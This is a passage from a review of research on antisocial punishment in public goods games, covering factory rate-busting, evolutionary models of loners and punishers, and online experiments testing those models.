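Withholding help is one of several ways that small communities can limit free riding with little sacrifice by anyone. Molho and colleagues also list gossip, ridicule and ostracism. Hadza foragers told Marlowe that they deal with a lazy or stingy person by moving camp. Players in the standard anonymous public goods game have none of these options. They cannot leave, talk about one another or choose new partners, so an angry player can only assign punishment points or contribute less.

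These responses have small downsides for the people who make them. Other replies to Guala cite evidence that people trust habitual gossips less, and that employees who report wrongdoing often suffer retaliation. In one set of experiments, participants paid to warn others about a selfish player and felt less annoyed afterwards.

In a survey of 57 countries that Molho and colleagues describe, people in more individualistic countries approved more of gossiping or doing nothing, and less of confronting or excluding an offender. In the sixteen-city experiment, students from more individualistic countries also punished antisocially less. Part of the reason may be that students elsewhere are readier to confront people, and a game that offers only confrontation could make them look more hostile than they are in daily life. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they punished free riders about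 as hard as students from the more individualistic countries did.

People could also use gossip and avoidance against those who are generous. Someone who resents a colleague's hard work can question her motives behind her back at little risk. Experiments in which players can only deduct money would not detect this, and the gossip research that Molho and colleagues review is about people who have broken a norm.

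### People punished for doing too much

The best-known real cases come from factories. At the Hawthorne Works near Chicago, researchers watched 14 men assemble telephone equipment in 1931 and 1932. Roethlisberger and Dickson's *Management and the Worker* (1939) describes how the men settled on a fair day's work. They ridiculed anyone who did much more as a "rate-buster" and sometimes punched him on the upper arm, which they called "binging". They also looked down on "chisellers", who did too little.

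On the surface this closely resembles perverse punishment. The company paid the men partly by the group's total output, so a fast worker raised his colleagues' pay in the short run, as a high contributor raises the other players' earnings in a public goods game. The men's dislike of both extremes also resembles that of the players Suleiman and Samid call norm-keepers.

But the men believed that if output rose, the company would cut the rate it paid for each piece or lay some of them off. They therefore saw restraint as the public good and the rate-buster as a free rider. Strikers who turn on a colleague for going to work see him the same way. In the standard public goods game, the MPCR doesn't fall when contributions rise, so a high contributor can't harm the others in this way. Players might still punish her out of a habit learned at work, but undergraduates have had little time to learn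 it.

A closer parallel would be someone who gives something up to harm a person whose efforts only benefit others. In one of the replies to Guala, Marco Casari describes a possible case from the Italian region where the pasture charters had once been in force. One night, apparently two people cut down 1,800 young grapevines, causing thousands of euros of damage. It was one of several such attacks in the same community within five years. Casari presents them as costly punishment, while Guala asks whether they were just jealousy between neighbours. Most of the culprits remain unknown, so no one can tell whether they targeted the owners for breaking a local norm or for being successful.

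Children's behaviour gives some reason to think that most people disapprove of punishing generous people. Molho and colleagues describe a third-party game with children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, including Berlin and the Shuar of Ecuador. In all six, children punished selfish players more than generous ones. They agreed more consistently that punishing generous players was wrong than that punishing selfish players was right.

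## Evolutionary models and laboratory tests of them

It is puzzling that anyone pays to punish generous people if even children agree that doing so is wrong. Evolutionary theorists have tried to explain how this behaviour could spread through a population. They came to the question late because most of their earlier models allowed only contributors to punish and only free riders to be punished.

### How strategies spread

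*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) describes a population of 100 players who each follow a fixed strategy. Five players at a time are drawn at random for a public goods game, which each may join or decline. Each contributor puts in 1 unit, and the total is tripled and divided equally among everyone who joined. Players who decline, whom later papers call loners, get a guaranteed 1 unit. If all five join and contribute, each earns a net 2 units. If all five join and nobody contributes, each earns nothing.

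Strategies spread by imitation. Players occasionally copy one another, and those with higher earnings are more likely to be copied. Very rarely, a player switches to a random strategy instead. Theorists call this a mutation, although the player may just be experimenting. The same mathematics can describe genetic evolution, with offspring in place of imitators.

If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next one appears. Almost everyone therefore follows the same strategy at any given moment, and theorists calculate the share of time the population spends with each strategy. A cooperation rate of 34 per cent in these models means that the whole population is cooperating about a third of the time, not that a third of the players are cooperating at any given moment.

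Without punishment, the population cycles from cooperation to defection to staying out, and back to cooperation. In a group of four contributors and one free rider (a "defector" in these models), each contributor earns 1.4 units and the defector earns 2.4, so defectors replace cooperators. Once everybody defects, nobody earns anything, and loners, who stay out and receive a safe unit, take over. The few players who still join are then in very small groups. With two participants, each contributed unit returns 1.5 units to the contributor, so the MPCR is above 1 and the dilemma disappears. Cooperators spread, the groups grow, the MPCR falls towards 0.6, and defectors return. The population spends 39 per cent of the time cooperating, 13 per cent defecting and 48 per cent staying out.

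Hauert and colleagues then added a fourth strategy, contributing and paying 0.3 units to fine each defector 1 unit. These punishers dominated the population 72 per cent of the time, and cooperators who did not punish dominated it another 14 per cent. A defector who appears among four punishers loses 4 units in fines, so nobody copies her. Punishers can lose ground only to cooperators who do not punish, known as second-order free riders, and only by chance, because the two earn the same when there is nobody to punish. If enough punishers disappear in this way, defectors spread and the cycle repeats until punishers return by way of the loners.

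This result depends on the loners. When everyone had to take part, defectors dominated the population almost all the time. A single punisher among four defectors contributes 1 unit, gets 0.6 back and spends 1.2 on fining the others, so she ends at −1.6, while each defector she fines ends at −0.4. Hauert and colleagues concluded that people are more likely to end up enforcing cooperation on one another if they are free to stay out of the project.

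### When anyone may punish anyone

*The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) kept this framework but let every player punish any type of player. Each player cooperates, defects or stays out as a loner, and decides separately whether to punish cooperators, defectors and loners. The three actions and eight ways of punishing make 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak calculated the outcome for 100,000 random combinations of payoffs, in which contributions were multiplied by between 1 and 5 and a punished player lost between one and five times what the punisher paid.

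| Share of time the population spends | Nobody may punish | Cooperators may punish defectors | Anyone may punish anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| Defecting | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Staying out | 48% | 8% | 37% |

Punishment more than doubled cooperation when only cooperators could use it and made no difference when everyone could. With the full set of strategies, cooperation stayed below half in more than 98 per cent of the 100,000 cases.

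This happens because the types replace one another in a cycle: defectors invade cooperators, loners invade defectors, and cooperators invade loners. If only cooperators can punish, only they can stop the type that would replace them, so the cycle tends to stop at cooperation. If everyone can punish, it can stop at any of the three types. The next table shows how much of the time each way of punishing prevailed.

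| Type | Its invader | Punishes only the invader | Punishes both other types | Punishes nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defectors | 21.3% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Defectors | Loners | 20.0% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Loners | Cooperators | 21.8% | 9.6% | 3.6% |

Strategies that punish their own type almost never survived, and those that punish only the harmless one of the other two types were rare.

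Under Hauert and colleagues' payoffs, a loner can benefit from punishing cooperators. Suppose a group has two cooperators and three loners. If the loners do nothing, the cooperators earn 2 units each and the loners 1, so others will copy the cooperators. If each loner fines both cooperators, the loners drop to 0.4 units and the cooperators to −1. The loners lose more than half their income, but they now earn more than the cooperators, which keeps their strategy from dying out.

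On this account, punishment is self-defence that works equally well for any type of player. Rand and Nowak point out that it is also wasteful, since everyone would gain if all players gave it up, but a strategy of punishing potential invaders would take over a population without punishment. High cooperation required a productive project and very weak fines. In the cases where the population cooperated more than 65 per cent of the time, fines averaged 0.11 units, compared with 7.45 across all cases.

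Strategies that punish cooperators prevailed about 40 per cent of the time, and loners account for roughly four fifths of that. The figure measures readiness to punish rather than acts of punishment. A population of only loners who would punish cooperators has no cooperators to punish, so no punishment occurs until a mutation does. In the sixteen cities, by contrast, players punished contributors round after round.

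The participants in the sixteen cities also could not opt out of the game. When Rand and Nowak removed the loners from their model, defectors dominated the population practically all the time, and for half of that time they were defectors who punish cooperators. A model of the game that experimenters run therefore produces plenty of antisocial punishment but none of the cooperation seen in Boston or Copenhagen. Rand and Nowak answer that people acquired their habits in daily life, where they can often decline to take part, and bring those habits to the laboratory. They also note that cooperation and antisocial punishment are inversely related across their simulated cases, as they are across the sixteen cities. But they knew of that correlation beforehand, so reproducing it is weaker support for the model than predicting a new pattern would have been.

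### Leaving the loners alone

The result depends heavily on what loners can do. In *Leaving the loners alone*, García and Traulsen (2012) assumed that players who stay out of the project can neither punish nor be punished. Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021), in *Reputation and punishment sustain cooperation in the optional public goods game*, report that under this assumption cooperators who punish defectors prevail, even though defectors can still punish cooperators.

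The cycle also explains this result. Loners can no longer use punishment to stop cooperators from replacing them, and defectors can no longer use it to stop loners. As in Hauert and colleagues' model, only cooperators can still punish the type that replaces them. Defectors gain no protection from punishing cooperators, because loners are the ones who replace defectors.

The disagreement is about which assumption is realistic. Rand and Nowak admit that it may seem strange for loners to seek out and punish people they have avoided, but reply that in their model such loners do better than those who keep to themselves. That is true only if loners can reach the cooperators, so neither assumption will suit every kind of joint project. A farmer who stays out of an irrigation scheme may be able to break its sluices, but someone who stays at home during a hunt can do little to the hunters while they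 are away.

Hauser, Nowak and Rand, in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* (2014), argued that mutations may be common because people often try things at random. An earlier model had suggested that frequent mutation helps cooperation by continually supplying new players who punish defectors. Hauser and colleagues showed that that result, too, depended on leaving out antisocial punishment. If players who experiment are as likely to start punishing cooperators as defectors, the effects of the two kinds of punishment cancel out. In the extreme case where nearly all change is random, the condition for cooperation to do well is exactly the same as without punishment.

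Sparing the loners from punishment made things worse in this situation, because cooperators and defectors spent money on punishing each other while the loners kept their income and became more common. García and Traulsen's result therefore holds only if mutations are rare enough.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that experimenting players choose among all strategies with equal probability, which real people probably do not do. In most places, participants in public goods games punish low contributors far more readily than high contributors from the start. If they have the same bias when they experiment with strategies, frequent mutation would again favour cooperation. The strength of this bias has to be measured in each population, because students in Minsk and Muscat did not show it in the first round.

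### Groups and neighbours

In all these models, any player can meet any other. Some theorists have suggested that antisocial punishment would disappear if people lived in separate groups, because groups that punish their own contributors should do worse than groups that punish free riders. Rand and Nowak wrote that selection between groups would always work against antisocial punishment.

Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, checked this with a population of 500 that divides into random groups. Members of successful groups have more offspring. After one or more generations, all the groups dissolve and everyone mixes and forms new ones. A contributor gives up 0.1 units and produces 0.9 for the group to share, so in a group of *n* they get 0.9/*n* back. Without punishment, contributing is worthwhile in groups of fewer than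 nine. The next table shows how punishment changed that limit when groups lasted a single generation.

| Who may punish | Cooperation evolves in groups of fewer than |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 |
| Cooperators only | 14 |
| Defectors only | 7 |
| Both | 9 |

Here too, prosocial and antisocial punishment cancelled each other out, and group size determined the outcome. Cooperation could survive in larger groups when groups stayed together for several generations, but antisocial punishment considerably reduced this benefit.

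The reason is that punishers can prevail only if they are common in their group. A large group of prosocial punishers and ordinary defectors moves towards cooperation if more than a third of its members are punishers at the start. If the defectors punish back, the share must exceed seven twelfths, or 58 per cent. (The paper gives five twelfths at one point, but its formula yields seven twelfths.) Randomly formed groups reach 58 per cent much less often than 33 per cent, particularly if they are large.

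Living in groups therefore does not always prevent antisocial punishment. However, the simulations started with all four strategies equally common, and antisocial punishers might never have become that common if they had started out rare. When fines were below 0.4 units instead of 0.5, adding antisocial punishers did not change the range of group sizes in which cooperation evolved.

Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, placed players on a grid with permanent neighbours. Each player takes part in five overlapping groups of five and copies only adjacent players. Cooperators can therefore form clusters and benefit mainly one another. When contributions were multiplied by 3.8, clustering was enough to sustain cooperation without punishment, and antisocial punishers rarely survived.

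When contributions were only tripled, punishing cooperators always died out if the grid contained only them and punishing defectors. Surprisingly, they survived when defectors who did not punish were added. These defectors formed a thin layer around each cluster of punishing cooperators. On the outer side of the layer, they displaced the antisocial punishers, who lost some of their payoff by punishing nearby cooperators. On the inner side, the cooperators punished the non-punishing defectors and displaced them. Each cluster expanded behind its layer until the antisocial punishers were gone, and the cooperators then displaced the remaining defectors.

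Antisocial punishment thus has its own second-order free riders, the defectors who do not punish. They protect cooperation only if punishing lowers the punisher's payoff enough to give them a sufficient advantage over defectors who punish. If it lowers the payoff too much, however, defectors win.

It also needs a very large population. In the run that Szolnoki and Perc illustrate, the grid had 640,000 players, and the punishing cooperators nearly died out before one small cluster began to grow. They think an earlier study of a similar grid found antisocial punishment more harmful because its population was too small. They may be right about the mathematics, but a village or a workplace is much closer in size to the populations in which the punishing cooperators die out by chance.

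### Institutions and reputations that players can see

Players in these models punish individually and don't know in advance whether they will be punished. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) instead lets players pay beforehand into a fund that punishes all defectors or one that punishes all contributors. The two funds cost the same and impose the same fines.

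If players could not see which funds existed, the antisocial fund reduced cooperation by about 6 percentage points. It never became common, but it had this effect because it gave defectors another way to displace cooperators. García and Traulsen use the example to warn against leaving out strategies merely because they look pointless.

The results changed when players could see the funds and adapt to them. Combining four ways of supporting the funds with sixteen plans for when to contribute, and adding the option to stay out, gave 65 strategies. Two kinds of player came to dominate together. Supporters pay for the prosocial fund and contribute, while opportunists pay for no fund and contribute only if they see a prosocial one.

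It is possible to work out how many supporters there will be. With five players, contributions that triple and a fund that costs 0.7 units, a supporter always earns 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four is a supporter, and nothing otherwise. If *x* is the share of opportunists, the two do equally well when

**2 × (1 − *x*⁴) = 1.3**

which gives an *x* of about 0.77. Only 23 per cent of players support the fund, but 73 per cent of groups contain at least one supporter and therefore cooperate. If supporters become rarer, opportunists more often end up in groups without a fund and earn less, so supporters recover. Anyone who tried to introduce an antisocial fund would have to defect to be consistent, and the fine of 1.5 units would cost her more than the 1 unit she saved by not contributing.

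In this model the second-order free riders are harmless, because they too respond to the threat of punishment that others pay for. The model resembles the Alpine pasture charters more than it does peer punishment in the laboratory. It also assumes that the fund works as intended. García and Traulsen mention corruption as one way real institutions may fail.

In the model by Podder and colleagues, everyone knows everyone else's reputation, which depends on what that person last did, and players can base their choice on the average reputation of their group. Groups play 11 rounds on average before they break up. The model's 88 strategies combine 11 plans for taking part with eight ways of punishing, and they allow anyone to punish cooperators.

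The outcome depended on how society ranked defectors and loners, neither of whom contributed. Reputation alone raised cooperation from about 20 to 40 per cent of choices if defectors had a worse reputation than loners, and otherwise had little effect. Reputation and punishment together made cooperation the most common choice, unless loners had the worst reputation. In the most favourable version, about three quarters or more of the players following each successful strategy punished nobody, and almost none punished cooperators. Players mostly responded to a bad group by withdrawing from it or no longer contributing.

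This agrees with Kamei and Putterman's finding that groups at Brown University did best when they could see how members had behaved in earlier rounds. But Podder and colleagues assumed that reputations are always accurate, whereas people who resent a generous colleague may spread false stories about her. Podder and colleagues also left out "counterintuitive" strategies, such as cooperating only among defectors, to keep the number of strategies manageable. García and Traulsen warn against this kind of omission, although nobody has shown that it matters here.

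### Whether punishing cooperators can help cooperation

All these theorists treat punishment of cooperators as harmful to cooperation, but *The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* finds that such punishment can help sustain cooperation if the punishers are conditional cooperators and their targets cooperate no matter what others do.

A likely reason is that unconditional cooperators sustain free riding. Someone who contributes 20 tokens every round, however little the others give, guarantees each free rider 8 tokens a round in the standard game. Conditional cooperators stop contributing when others stop, so free riders lose that income. If punishment turned unconditional cooperators into conditional ones, free riders would earn less in the long run.

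The argument resembles the case for punishing second-order free riders, because in both cases the target contributes but does nothing to discourage free riding. It probably explains little of the antisocial punishment seen in the laboratory. Players can distinguish cooperators who discourage free riding from those who don't only by watching their reactions over several rounds, and the standard design prevents players from tracking one another between rounds. The people who punished cooperators in the experiments were also often low contributors. Still, the argument shows that we cannot assume antisocial punishment harms cooperation merely because it targets cooperators.

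### What the assumptions decide

These models reach opposite conclusions mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who may punish whom and what players know about one another. Hauert and colleagues showed that punishers could establish themselves in a population that had none, which had been hard to explain with earlier theories. Rand and Nowak then showed that this result depended on not allowing anyone else to punish. Anyone who argues that humans evolved to punish free riders because it supports cooperation now has to explain what kept others from punishing cooperators.

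Calculations cannot establish whether loners in fact attack people who cooperate, how often people experiment, or whether our ancestors' groups were small enough. The 34 per cent is an average over payoffs that Rand and Nowak drew at random from ranges they had chosen. Nobody knows how often real projects fall in each part of those ranges, so the percentages are not forecasts. The models also do not specify motives. A loner who punishes cooperators out of envy follows the same strategy as one who does it out of fear, so the models do not conflict with the experiments on revenge, rivalry or resentment.

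### Testing the loners

Rand and Nowak predicted from their model that people who would rather stay out of the game would contribute little when they had to take part, and that these people would be the ones who punished high contributors. In 2010 they tested both predictions with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments.

In the first experiment, 73 people could play a one-shot public goods game in groups of four or take a fixed 50 cents. Each player had 40 cents, and the experimenters doubled any contributions. About a third opted out. Everyone then had to play the same game with new partners, without knowing the result of the first game. Those who had opted out contributed about 20 cents on average, and the others about 30. Another 51 people played only the compulsory game and gave similar amounts overall, so the earlier choice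 does not seem to have affected contributions.

The second experiment had 196 participants, a quarter of whom opted out of the first game. The compulsory game included punishment at a ratio of 1:3. Participants stated in advance whether they would spend 0, 4 or 8 cents on punishing someone who gave 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 cents. On average, they would spend about 2.5 cents on punishing someone who gave nothing and 1.4 cents on someone who gave everything. People who had opted out spent significantly more than the others on punishing full contributors, even after adjustment for their own contributions, but no more on punishing those who gave 20 cents or less.

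Both predictions therefore held, but the second experiment supports the model less well than it seems to. In the model, most punishment of cooperators comes from loners. In the experiment, people who had opted out spent on average about twice as much as the others on punishing anyone who gave at least as much as they did. But they made up only a quarter of the participants, so they accounted for roughly two fifths of this antisocial punishment, and people who had chosen to play accounted for the rest.

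Pessimism about other people could also explain the difference more simply. Someone who planned to contribute nothing would earn more by opting out only if she expected the other three to give less than 20 cents in total. Those who joined gave an average of 30 cents each, so opting out was a sign of great pessimism or great caution. Rand and Nowak adjusted for participants' self-reported willingness to take risks, but did not ask participants what they expected others to do. Weber and colleagues' experiment in four countries showed how much such expectations matter. People who expect the worst of strangers may contribute little and punish widely without having acquired any habits as loners, and Rand and Nowak acknowledge that theirs is not the only possible explanation.

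Rand and Nowak's other evidence comes from the first round with punishment in the sixteen cities, when nobody could yet be retaliating. In Minsk, Muscat, Samara, Riyadh and Dnipropetrovsk, players were about as likely to punish someone who had given as much as they had or more as someone who had given less. Rand and Nowak take this as a sign of what participants brought from daily life. In Athens and Istanbul, however, players were clearly more likely to punish low contributors in that round, so some of the hostility to contributors there may have developed during the game. The groups had also already played ten rounds together without punishment, so their choices don't reflect only habits from outside the game.

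Podder and colleagues doubt that online workers are representative, since many play such games professionally. They cite more recent in-person experiments that found no significant antisocial punishment among people from the general population who knew that the other players came from the same villages or small towns. They suggest that social norms carry over into such a game even when the rules do not mention reputation. These experiments differed from the online ones in participants, setting and degree of anonymity, so the comparison cannot show which of these explains the different results.

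Another experiment bears on the models' assumption that people copy whoever earns most. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Victoire D'Amico found that participants in a public goods game were more interested in learning from successful players than in learning what most players did, and that learning from successful players discouraged contributing. The models predict the same effect in a compulsory game without punishment. It is harder to find out whether people also copy how a successful player punishes, because in the standard design they never see whom that player has punished.
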